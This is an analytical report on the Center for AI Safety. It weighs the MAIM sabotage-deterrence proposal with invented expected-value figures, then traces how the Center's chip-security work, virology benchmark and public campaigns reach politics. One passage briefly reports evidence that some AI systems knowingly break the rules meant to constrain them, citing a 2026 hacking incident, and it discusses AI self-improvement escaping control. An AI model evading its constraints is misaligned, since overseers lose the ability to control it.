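A small model makes it easier to see how much each objection matters. All its numbers are invented. Suppose that a state gains 100 if it races and succeeds, loses 50 if it races and rivals sabotage the project, and gets 0 if it stays out. If *p* is the chance of effective sabotage, racing is worth on average:

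100(1 − *p*) − 50*p* = 100 − 150*p*

This falls below zero only if *p* is more than two thirds. Even a threat with a 60 per cent chance of success would leave racing worth 10.

Sabotage works only if rivals detect the project, decide to act and succeed, so *p* is the product of those three chances. If they are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.8, *p* is 0.28 and racing is worth 58. If they are 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9, *p* is about 0.77 and racing is worth about minus 15, so a government that cared only about the average outcome would not race. If all three chances were equal, each would have to be above 0.87 to deter such a government.

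A government decides whether to race based on its own estimate of the chances, which may be wrong. A government that dislikes large gambles might also stay out of the race at a lower *p*. Abecassis counts this in MAIM's favour, though he warns that fear of losing the race could make leaders accept risks they would normally avoid.

Delaney made a real estimate of a similar kind when he reviewed the debate in late 2025. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thought it 60 per cent likely that Chinese sabotage would set American AI back by at least six months. If that happened, he thought it 60 per cent likely that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these give the whole sequence about a 25 per cent chance, even though he thought each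 step more likely than not. The figures are one researcher's judgments, and delaying American AI by six months is much easier than preventing a race.

### Would rivals see the project in time?

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments could easily watch the wrong things. Satellites can find datacentres, and customs records can help to count chips, but neither would reveal a better algorithm, which can matter as much. His example is R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost considerably less to build than leading American models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

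A developer might also put a breakthrough to use before a rival's intelligence service understands it. Spies would have many places to watch, since at least a dozen American companies are developing leading models, some at several sites. The spying could itself cause a crisis, because a spy who can tell how far a rival has got can often steal its work as well, and the rival may not believe that the spy came only to check.

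Arnold worries that American analysts could overestimate or underestimate China's progress. They might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it was racing, leading the United States to sabotage a harmless project. Or they might miss a new design that put China far ahead. If each side also fears that the other is about to attack because of bad information, it has a reason to attack first.

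Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make states accept them. Abecassis points out that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish activity it can't see, but it needs the threat to get the inspections that would let it see. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something else the rival values, such as ordinary datacentres or targets unrelated to AI, but the rival would regard that as blackmail.

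Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself. They argue that poor visibility would push frightened governments towards early strikes even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and that their own proposals are meant to improve visibility. This is a good argument for inspections, but it doesn't show that the threat of sabotage would deter a project that rivals can't see.

Their argument is stronger for the present, since rivals' chance of detecting a giant datacentre is probably close to the 0.95 in the example. The chance of finding out what the AI systems inside it are doing is surely lower.

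### Where would the line be?

Progress in AI comes in small steps, unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney ask which step China would treat as going too far. A country could keep adding chips and training slightly larger models without ever doing anything that plainly justified an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the line at an intelligence recursion, which Abecassis thinks is about as late as a rival could act. He also doubts that outsiders could recognise the moment, because AI's help to researchers grows smoothly. When a company trains a model to write better software, it also makes the model better at AI research, whether or not it meant to. Developers can also improve a model a good deal after training by giving it better tools. Even they can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do,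 and a foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond. They add that a threat can work without a precise line. Laws often use words like "reasonable", and people still obey them. The milder steps on the ladder could also make the line clearer.

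The comparison with law is weaker than it looks, because people know roughly what "reasonable" means only after courts have applied the word in thousands of cases, and no court would settle what counts as a dangerous AI project. Delaney gives a better example. Nobody has said exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia is probably more careful than it would be if it knew that nobody would shoot. Vague threats can therefore make a state cautious. It is much less certain that they can stop a long series of small, profitable steps that each look like ordinary business.

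Abecassis would draw the line far earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering enough of them to train a leading model. Rivals could check this much more easily, but some of AI's benefits would arrive later. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states might adopt earlier lines if a recursion proved too close to superintelligence. The two sides mainly disagree about how much ordinary AI progress to give up for a wider margin of safety.

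### Would sabotage stop a project or only delay it?

MAIM relies mostly on deterrence by denial, which means convincing a state that its attempt would fail. The alternative, deterrence by punishment, means convincing the state that it would regret the attempt even if it succeeded. Denial usually causes less alarm, but it needs a high success rate, and Abecassis doubts that sabotage could achieve one.

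If saboteurs corrupted a training run, the developers would probably notice and go back to an earlier saved copy. Malicious software could destroy hardware, as the Stuxnet worm did in Iran's nuclear programme, but even Stuxnet, a celebrated success, probably damaged only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI hardware comes in several types and sits in many buildings under different owners, who could turn off the power once they noticed an attack. It would also be hard to hit enough sites with missiles. In the war games that Abecassis had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects and slowed them down but never stopped them, though he admits that this is a small sample.

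A modest chance of recovery changes the result of the worked example. Suppose that one sabotaged project in five recovers and wins the full 100. A sabotaged racer now loses 20 on average instead of 50, so *p* has to exceed 83 per cent to deter it. The determined and watchful rivals, at 77 per cent, would no longer deter it. If one project in three recovered, even certain sabotage would leave the racer no worse off on average than staying out.

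In a close race, though, delaying a rival could work nearly as well as stopping it. Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States in early 2025. If the advantage comes from being well ahead, a leader delayed by six months may lose it. Delaney also describes an easier form of sabotage, in which China hides malicious code in an American model or merely claims to have done so. The United States might then be afraid to use the model in its armed forces, where it would matter most.

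The RAND commentators raised a different objection. A government loses its project whether it gives it up or races and is sabotaged, so the threat gives it little extra reason not to race. In the example, the loss of 50 becomes 0, and racing is then never worse than staying out, however likely sabotage is. The objection is slightly overstated, because a failed race would also waste a great deal of money and might cause a military crisis. But whether the threat deters racing depends heavily on the size of that extra loss, which nobody knows.

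The example also assigns 0 to a state that stays out, which assumes that its rivals stay out too. If a rival could win instead, and losing counts as −100, then racing and being sabotaged, at −50, is better than losing. Each government therefore has to believe that the threat will stop the others as well.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A determined racer would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. Rising pressure might steer it away from a recursion and towards safer methods. If it carried on regardless, rivals would at least know its intentions. These effects are plausible, but they are ways sabotage might slow and shape a race that deterrence had failed to prevent. Hendrycks and Khoja still believe that no state would try to build superintelligence if it expected rivals to respond this way.

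Companies also do much of the racing. Abecassis suggests that a government might let its companies keep racing because it feared that any interference would make the country lose its lead. A Chinese threat would then have to frighten the US government enough to restrain firms it had been encouraging.

### Would rivals be frightened enough to act?

In a collection of RAND papers, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI won't overturn nuclear deterrence. An attacker would have to destroy practically every enemy weapon at once, without ever having tested the plan. The defender could use decoys, move its launchers at random, keep its command systems off any outside network, and find other ways to deliver a bomb. If Fearon is right, a country with nuclear weapons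 could survive a rival's superintelligence, and would have much less reason to risk a war to prevent it. (The donors to the RAND initiative behind the collection include Jaan Tallinn, who also funds the Center and the Action Fund.)

Mueller, who also wrote for the collection, replies in effect that fear of a disarming strike could be enough to make a government attack, even though such a strike may be technically impossible. This supports the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that rivals would act, but it makes the resulting standoff sound much less safe.

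In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from early 2026, Mazarr expects no single moment frightening enough to provoke sabotage. He thinks superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, and at different times in different fields. Even a brilliant weapon design would need to be tested and manufactured. Wildeford and Delaney add that China might keep up by stealing American models. An unsigned reply beneath their essay, apparently by someone who worked on the strategy paper, says such theft is arguably a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap that makes a rival dangerous.

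Hendrycks and Khoja answer the point about China's small lag by arguing that a recursion could be fast. When Abecassis objects that a recursion might be over before anyone could react, they say it would probably take months or years. Both answers can be right only if AI improves neither too fast nor too slowly. If it improves very fast, rivals find out too late, and if it improves slowly, nobody gets far enough ahead to be worth attacking. Delaney notes the same trade-off and thinks the middle range is the likely one. Nobody has yet observed a full recursion, so this is largely a guess, and the case for MAIM depends on it more than on anything else.

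### Would a nuclear power dare?

Sabotage of a superpower's most valuable technology might start a war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the Trump administration said it might respond to a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might well risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

This is awkward for Hendrycks and Khoja, who cite a similar American threat as an example of a vague line that works. That threat deters the saboteur. If it protects power stations, it may also protect datacentres, and China would then hesitate to carry out the cyberattacks that MAIM depends on.

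Physical attacks would be harder still. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine either power starting a war over activity that looks harmless. But they say a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's leading AI systems were plainly improving themselves rapidly.

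Suppose fear of retaliation lowered the will to act in the more favourable version of the example from 0.9 to 0.6. The chance of effective sabotage would fall from 77 to 51 per cent, and racing would be worth about 23. With the other two numbers unchanged, the will to act has to be above 0.78 for the threat to deter racing. Few governments could persuade a rival that they were nearly 80 per cent certain to attack a nuclear power.

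A state could compensate by threatening something worse. If sabotage came with wider attacks that raised the racer's loss from 50 to 300, *p* would need to exceed only 25 per cent, and even the half-hearted rivals in the first case, where *p* was 28 per cent, would deter it. But a more dangerous threat is harder to carry out. If the prospect of a wider war lowered the rivals' will to act from 0.5 to 0.4, *p* would drop to about 22 per cent and racing would again be the better choice. Abecassis expects that states would move towards this kind of punishment because mere delay is a weak deterrent, and thinks that this would make the standoff far more dangerous.

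The RAND commentators called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage in response can be self-defence. They expect opinion to shift their way, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Opinion may well change, but a strike would avoid retaliation only if its victim also saw it as self-defence, and it is hard to picture Washington seeing a Chinese attack on an American company that way. Delaney thinks China would do better if it also restrained its own projects, because it could then offer a joint slowdown and would not look like a competitor trying to get ahead.

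A state other than the two leading powers may be the most likely to strike. Delaney suspects that Russia has more reason to do so than China, because Russia has little hope of keeping up in AI by other means. The state leading in AI might also attack. Another RAND paper, Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, considers wars started to secure the gains from AI as well as wars started to deny them to a rival.

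### Prevention and retaliation

The deepest disagreement is over the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Mazarr writes that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War. Each superpower could still retaliate after a first strike, so neither gained by striking first, and both could safely wait in a crisis. Under MAIM, a state that waits may lose its only chance to act. The RAND commentary warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

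Hendrycks and Khoja say that such criticisms hold MAIM to the standards of a different theory. They write that they used the nuclear comparison as a teaching aid and that the argument depends on the features of AI. They are clearly right that Wildeford and Delaney's objection about identifying the attacker doesn't apply, because MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. But this doesn't reduce the pressure to act early. A government that acts in advance has to trust a forecast instead of responding to an attack it has already seen.

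Mazarr would rather make AI projects hard to attack. Under his alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to strike each other's AI programmes. The United States would disperse and protect its datacentres, watch China closely, keep investing so that it didn't fall far behind, and prepare the rest of society for accidents and misuse. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to make the AI industry more resilient, and like Mazarr they take the Cold War as their model.

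This is nearly the opposite of Hendrycks's advice, which is to keep the largest projects exposed. Which approach is right again depends on how quickly superintelligence arrives. If it comes gradually, protecting datacentres removes a temptation to attack and has little downside. If one country could leap ahead within months, the same protection would shield the project that everyone else feared. A promise not to strike would also be least reliable in that situation, which is when it would matter most. Mazarr concedes that promises alone wouldn't be enough.

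Some writers who fear losing control of AI still see merit in MAIM. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that a regime of mutual sabotage would probably be safer than an open arms race if each side could see and disrupt the other's projects. It adds that states could still build a disastrous system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also prefer deterrence to racing in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). But they warn that if projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, which would be dangerously unstable.

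### Could states simply agree to hold back?

"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects a moratorium because each side would suspect the other of cheating. A formal model from RAND, presented in Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), partly supports this view. In the model, two countries each choose either a baseline pace or a faster one with less attention to safety. Exactly one of them will develop AGI, and it receives a larger reward if being first is an advantage. Their choices affect which country gets there first and how dangerous the resulting system is.

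If the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks of hurrying, both countries have reason to hurry, and neither can safely slow down alone. Both might still be better off if they slowed down together, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If the perceived risks outweigh the advantage, they may still hurry, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable.

This model leaves out sabotage. Adding it would reduce the expected reward for being first, which is how MAIM is supposed to work. A greater fear of accidents would have a similar effect without any threats. Hendrycks and colleagues partly rely on this fear, since they expect states to worry about a rival losing control. A government worried enough to risk a war would presumably also consider a treaty. The model assumes that both countries see the same benefits and risks, and it is far from clear that Washington and Beijing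 do.

### The evidence from 2026

The clearest support for MAIM is evidence that datacentres are vulnerable. In early March 2026, Iranian drones or missiles hit three Amazon datacentres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. These are believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on datacentres in a conflict (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The strikes forced the sites offline and disrupted banking, payments and delivery apps. An analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explained that attackers can shut down a whole site by knocking out some of its cooling equipment, without hitting the computers.

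The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* recounts that in October, Ukrainian drones disabled three datacentres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian datacentres. The attacks appeared to be aimed at Russia's AI ambitions, according to KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*. If so, they are the closest real case yet to the sabotage Hendrycks and colleagues described.

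But these attacks took place in wars that had already begun, and neither attacker was trying to stop a superintelligence. An Iranian news agency said Iran chose the Bahrain site for its possible role in American military and intelligence work. Ukraine struck a nuclear power's datacentres without a nuclear response, which is mildly reassuring about escalation. But it had been fighting Russia for more than four years, so its experience is a poor guide to what would happen if China attacked an American datacentre in peacetime.

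The Amazon strikes also show how hard it would be to keep an attack limited. The American armed forces run some of their work on Amazon's cloud, which also serves banks and taxi apps. That supports the advice from Hendrycks and colleagues to keep the most sensitive AI projects in separate, remote places. But the strikes also confirmed that datacentres are vulnerable, which gives governments a reason to protect them. A former White House technology official told the *Guardian* that sites in the Middle East might need missile defences. Defences built against Iran would also make it harder for anyone else to sabotage a dangerous project there.

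The claim that governments would seriously consider such strikes has gained a little support. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a report by a national security adviser from the Obama years who wants the United States to begin preparing drills in response to China's AI development. This is the view of only one former official, but in March 2025 hardly anyone with that background was discussing such strikes in public.

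An intelligence recursion also looks closer than it did. Rendall and colleagues write that AI coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering, and that the early stages of AI improving itself are arguably already visible. They cite evidence that some AI systems knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them, including investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In November 2026, Wang also warned about unconstrained self-improvement. All this strengthens the argument that a recursion could be possible and hard to control. It also supports the critics' worry about the red line, because automation has advanced step by step and neither superpower has publicly said which step would provoke it.

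The strategy's prediction about how governments would think has fared worst. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a *TIME* article by the people who proposed the strategy, predicted that MAIM would "become the default regime" as nations recognized the possibility. In early 2026, Mazarr found that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to see the competition that way. American officials assumed they were ahead and would stay there, and most reports suggested that Chinese experts expected a gradual contest in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They also quote President Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which does not suggest that he expects a lead to provoke sabotage.

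The claim that agreed restraint can't work is still largely untested. Meta's delay of one model shows that some restraint is possible under competition, but not that two rival governments could trust each other to hold back for years. To build that trust, they would need reliable ways to check what large datacentres are doing. MAIM needs the same checks to become stable. If they worked well enough for that, the main objection to a moratorium would be much weaker.

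## By what routes does the Center's research reach politics?

The Center writes policy papers and builds tests of what AI systems can do, and since 2025 it has also campaigned to the public. All of this work is meant to reach people with power over AI, but the Action Fund has openly promoted only the strategy paper. The Center itself took its virology test results to companies and readers, and by October 2026 it was collecting signatures to deliver to lawmakers.

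### From the strategy paper to the chip campaign

On 6 March 2025 Varun Krovi, the Action Fund's executive director, urged policymakers to adopt "Superintelligence Strategy". In the Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*, he called it "not a theoretical exercise; it's a call to action" and the "most implementable approach yet" to national security in the age of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues posted the expert version of the paper to a preprint server the next day.

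Krovi named Hendrycks as one of the paper's three authors but did not mention that he was also the Action Fund's president. Krovi described the paper as the Center's, and the Center calls it "our paper" in its newsletter, although the other two authors, Schmidt and Wang, worked elsewhere.

Within two weeks, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund announced its recommendations for the AI Action Plan, and Frazier and colleagues released their interview with Hendrycks on a national security law podcast.

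The Action Fund did not go on to campaign for the whole strategy. In March, Krovi had told policymakers that "any state's aggressive pursuit of AI dominance" would face the threat of sabotage, which presumably applies to the United States too. None of the later statements on the Action Fund's list is about deterrence, and from September 2025 they are all about the Chip Security Act.

That bill overlaps with the paper's discussion of compute security but is narrower. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted governments to keep records of advanced chips and discussed features that manufacturers could build into them. One was a location check based on signal delays, and another was geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside an approved area. They also raised the possibility of chips that disable themselves.

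The Center for AI Safety Action Fund kept the location check from its president's paper but distanced itself from the paper's other features. When it answered Nvidia's objections in December 2025, it stressed that the bill requires no kill switch or geofencing, both of which the paper had suggested nine months earlier. The change is not surprising, because an organisation defending a bill has to defend what the bill says, but a reader who knew only the campaign would not learn how much further the paper's proposals went.

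Most of these ideas were also older than the paper. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2024 RAND report that had already discussed chip licensing, and Tallinn's advisers proposed their grant for research on export controls that same year. The paper collected existing proposals and gave them a new rationale, which was to keep chips from terrorists while the great powers deterred each other.

It is therefore hard to say that the paper led to the bill. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the bill was introduced in May 2025. That was two months after the paper, so the paper could have influenced the bill's sponsors. But they could just as easily have taken the idea from earlier work, and no public document traces it to Hendrycks.

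The Action Fund publicly recommended a method of location verification that was already in a House draft. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, lists "ping-based location verification through a trusted, landmark server" as one acceptable method. The Action Fund's first explainer, published ten weeks later, recommended the same method under the same name. The Action Fund may have suggested the wording in private, but drafts of bills don't record who proposed each phrase.

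The first item in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Action Fund Policy Priorities* is American chip manufacturing. The paper also urges this, and both cite the risk of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. But Krovi's earlier work on the CHIPS and Science Act is at least as likely a source for this priority.

### The virology benchmark

A measurement can reach more people than a policy paper, because those who reject the policy may still use the number. The Center's best example is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can work out what has gone wrong in a virology experiment.

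Researchers from the Center and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, did most of the work, with help from 57 expert virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. The OECD's *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, also credits the MIT Media Lab and UFABC, a Brazilian university.

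The Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark* describes a test of 322 questions, which combine text with other material such as images. It calls the questions "Google-proof", meaning a web search won't easily turn up the answers. Virologists with doctoral-level training wrote and checked them. The questions are meant to test practical knowledge that people pick up in a laboratory and seldom write down, including the ability to recognise a problem by sight.

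OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8 per cent on the 322 questions, while the human experts averaged 22.1 per cent. Because virologists specialise, the researchers also compared o3 with each expert on questions from that expert's own field, and o3 beat 94 per cent of the experts. All but one of the leading models outperformed the human experts.

These results are striking, though o3 still got more than half the questions wrong. The exam compared AI systems with specialists. It did not measure whether an amateur with an AI assistant could grow a dangerous virus, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. In the AI Frontiers article, Hendrycks and his co-author Laura Hiscott warned that public AI systems risked "turning amateurs into capable threat actors". The benchmark makes that more plausible by showing that expert advice is easier to get, but other evidence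 is needed to show that amateurs could use that advice to grow a virus.

Along with the scores, the researchers published a policy recommendation that companies could adopt without waiting for a law. They wanted companies to keep the most dangerous virology skills out of AI systems that anyone can use. Scientists at institutions with suitable safety procedures could still get access through "know-your-customer" checks, in which the company verifies who a user is, as banks do.

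xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, apparently did adopt part of it. The Center wrote that xAI had "added new safeguards" because of the paper, but did not describe them. Hendrycks was xAI's safety adviser, so he could also have made the case to the company directly. These safeguards are the benchmark's clearest practical effect, and they involved neither a legislator nor the Action Fund.

Hendrycks had also used the benchmark in a policy argument about a week before its results reached the news. The version of "Superintelligence Strategy" dated 14 April 2025 argues that AI could lower the barriers to making biological weapons, and it cites the benchmark, which provided a measurement for part of that claim.

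The database of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recorded the result on 22 April. Software writes the database's summaries, and the OECD warns readers not to treat them as its own views, so the entry is not official recognition. It shows little more than that the result had received enough press attention for a monitoring system to detect it.

The benchmark came out about seven months too late to serve as evidence for SB 1047. It also has no direct bearing on the Chip Security Act, because a test of AI systems does not help measure chip smuggling.

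The published scores are out of date, because o3 was released in April 2025 and companies have since released much stronger models. Higher scores would add little to the policy argument, though, because o3 already beat most specialists in their own fields. A government deciding how strict to be would learn more from experiments in which untrained people attempt harmless laboratory tasks, some with AI and some without.

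### Other research aimed at government

In October 2025 the Center and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI systems can complete a wide range of real projects that people do on computers. When announcing the index, the Center said it was "intended to inform policy", as well as AI researchers and businesses, about the effects of automation. Informing lawmakers about automation is a much less specific aim than supporting a particular bill, and people who disagree about taxes, welfare or regulation could all use the same figures.

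The Center has since built a more direct route to the national security agencies, the Frontier Security Institute. The Center's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) announced the institute on 2 June and described it as a "translation layer" between advanced AI and the national security world. The institute's head, Isaac Harris, served in the Navy for 23 years and once advised the secretary of defence on China and technology security. Kim, the Center's new president, had worked on training xAI's Grok models.

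The institute belongs to the charity, not the Action Fund. The tax rules allow this, and the institute's staff can explain the Center's findings to defence officials as often as they like without using the charity's lobbying allowance.

The Center also reaches policymakers through its publications. It produces a free newsletter for readers with no technical background and funds the magazine *AI Frontiers*. When it announced Josué Estrada as chief operating officer, the Center called the magazine one of its "flagship communications platforms" and mentioned "growing alliances with policymakers". For example, the newsletter reported the virology scores and the recommendation, then directed readers to the article by Hendrycks and Hiscott for more analysis.

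### Campaigning to the public

In May 2025 the Center hired John Sherman, an award-winning journalist, as its first widely publicised director of public engagement. Sherman had started a podcast about human extinction from AI in late 2023 and gained more than 150,000 YouTube subscribers in 18 months. In *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, the Center promised more podcasts, "emotionally resonant" video advertisements, work with influencers and local organising. Sherman would also be its national spokesperson.

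His language was unlike a research paper's. In the Center's press release, he said that extinction meant "everyone you know and love, slaughtered" and that building uncontrollable machines "needs to stop". In the same release, Hendrycks said more mildly that the public deserved to know about superintelligence and "have a say in the matter".

The appointment did not last. A forum user, dirk, wrote that the Center had fired Sherman for saying that members of the public would try to destroy AI laboratories if they understood the danger. This account is second-hand, based on a social media post by the podcaster Liron Shapira. It is unclear when the dismissal happened, but people were arguing about it on the forum by November 2025.

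Some of them thought the Center had given in to a pressure campaign and punished a prediction as if it were a threat. Another replied that a spokesperson has to consider how unstable listeners may take such remarks, even if the remarks are legal and don't call for violence. A third said that an organisation seeking legislation needs allies, and that an employee's public comments can make everyone else's work harder. The last explanation fits the Center's position well, but it is an outsider's guess.

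The Center later advertised in its *AI Layoffs and Automated Warfare* for a head of public engagement. On 8 June 2026, six days after announcing Kim's appointment, it gave the job to Rochelle Nadhiri, who had run communications at the trading app Robinhood and managed a $50 million research fund at Meta. The Center for AI Safety (2026) said she would turn its research into "narratives that reach and move audiences beyond the technical community". Kim said the Center already led in research and was ready to do the same with its "impact on policy and culture".

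The new post differs from Sherman's in tone and in how it relates to research. Sherman came with an established message about extinction and a plan to spread it. Nadhiri's work is supposed to start from the Center's findings, and it covers relations with journalists, policymakers and the general public.

In a release dated 8 October 2026, the Center for AI Safety announced that it had launched three initiatives in a week to mobilise online creators, the music industry and others. One was almost certainly Team Human, a campaign led by video creators with more than 300 million subscribers between them, including the engineer and entertainer Mark Rober and the science channel Kurzgesagt. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) introduced the campaign to the Center's newsletter readers on 13 October.

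Other AI safety groups had tried this before the Center. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that such groups were approaching science educators and people who already made videos about AI, including the hosts of Veritasium, a YouTube channel with more than 20 million subscribers. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, was among the groups working with creators.

Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* asks visitors to sign a call for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The campaign calls on governments to track AI chips as they track nuclear materials, restrict how and when companies build new systems, and create an international watchdog modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It also supports a halt to smarter-than-human AI until scientists agree it can be safe and the public consents. The Center promises to deliver the signatures to lawmakers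 in Washington and Brussels, and the form collects a postal code so that each signature can go to the signer's own representative.

People have now argued for chip tracking for three different reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues mainly wanted to keep chips from terrorists, the Action Fund wants to keep them from China, and Team Human wants to slow AI development everywhere. These aims would lead to quite different rules about who may buy chips and what they may do with them.

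The campaign also goes further than the Action Fund, which has not called for slowing AI down in its listed statements. The research organisation therefore makes bolder demands than the lobbying organisation.

### When a campaign counts as lobbying

Team Human is plainly political, but that does not make it lobbying for tax purposes. An appeal to the public counts as lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation. The pledge takes a view and asks people to act, but it refers to no specific legislation. "Slow down AI" is a goal that Congress could pursue through many different laws or none.

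The Center would have to count the cost as lobbying if it emailed the signatories to ask them to tell their representatives to vote for the Chip Security Act, or if its staff handed the signatures to a senator and asked for a vote on the bill.

If the Center drafted its own chip-tracking law and asked people to support it, the draft would count as specific legislation even before anyone introduced it. A treaty that needs the Senate's approval counts as legislation once the president's representatives start negotiating it. If a campaign for an international agreement makes a general call for a treaty before talks begin, that is therefore not lobbying, but the same call could become lobbying once they do.

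The law is vaguer for charities that haven't opted for a fixed spending limit, and such a charity might face more scrutiny if it delivered a petition to legislators. In either case, the rules govern what a charity may spend its money on and were never meant to measure its political influence. A video that reaches tens of millions of voters without naming a bill may influence politics more than a lobbyist's meeting with a committee member.

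### Which came first

The Action Fund backed SB 1047 more than a year before the Center released either the strategy paper or the virology benchmark, so neither could have prompted that campaign. From March 2025, research and political work often appeared within weeks of each other.

| Date | Research | Politics and public campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | | The Action Fund co-sponsors SB 1047 |
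| September 2024 | | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| 6–7 March 2025 | "Superintelligence Strategy" goes online | The Action Fund urges policymakers to adopt it |
| 18 March 2025 | | The Action Fund announces its advice on the AI Action Plan |
| April 2025 | Virology Capabilities Test | xAI adds safeguards, according to the Center |
| May 2025 | | Members of Congress introduce the Chip Security Act; the Center hires Sherman |
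| July 2025 | | A draft of the bill lists ping-based location checks |
| September 2025 | Hendrycks and Khoja defend the strategy paper | The Action Fund opens its chip campaign |
| October 2025 | Remote Labor Index | |
| March 2026 | | The Action Fund formally endorses the Chip Security Act |
| June 2026 | | The Center announces the Frontier Security Institute and hires Nadhiri |
| October 2026 | | The Center announces its creator campaigns and promotes Team Human |

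## Do the Center's political aims shape its research?

The Center's political aims have probably influenced which subjects it studies and how it announces its findings, but there is much less evidence that they change the findings themselves. People who call the Center biased may mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence against it |
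|---|---|---|
| Politics picks the topics | New research subjects appear after the Action Fund takes up a cause | The researchers had chosen the subjects before there was anything to lobby for |
| Politics affects study design or results | Errors and judgement calls mostly make AI look more dangerous | The Center publishes awkward results, or uses the method that gives the less alarming number |
| Politics affects presentation | Titles and announcements go further than the data | Announcements state the limits as clearly as the findings |
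| Donors or business interests steer all of this | Findings favour the Center's donors and partners | The Center publishes things that hurt them |

### The critics and the replies

People who distrust the Center want quite different things from it. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes the wider dispute as one among many competing ideologies.

Opponents of AI regulation tend to see the Center for AI Safety as a lobbying group that also does research. InfluenceWatch, which the conservative Capital Research Center runs, classifies the charity as an "AI Regulation Advocacy Group" but makes no argument about its research. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, counts the charity among a network of groups that a few rich donors built up, mostly through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In her view, the network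 makes a speculative fear look like a broad scientific concern.

The strongest version of this case is that the Center can tell lawmakers the matter is urgent whatever its tests show. It decides which dangerous abilities to test for. If AI scores well, the Center can say the danger has arrived, and if AI scores badly, the low score becomes the baseline for a later announcement of rapid growth. The man who directs the research is also president of the group that lobbies those lawmakers.

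Some well-known attacks of this kind target AI safety groups in general. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* quotes David Sacks, the former White House adviser, who blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. The article does not mention the Center.

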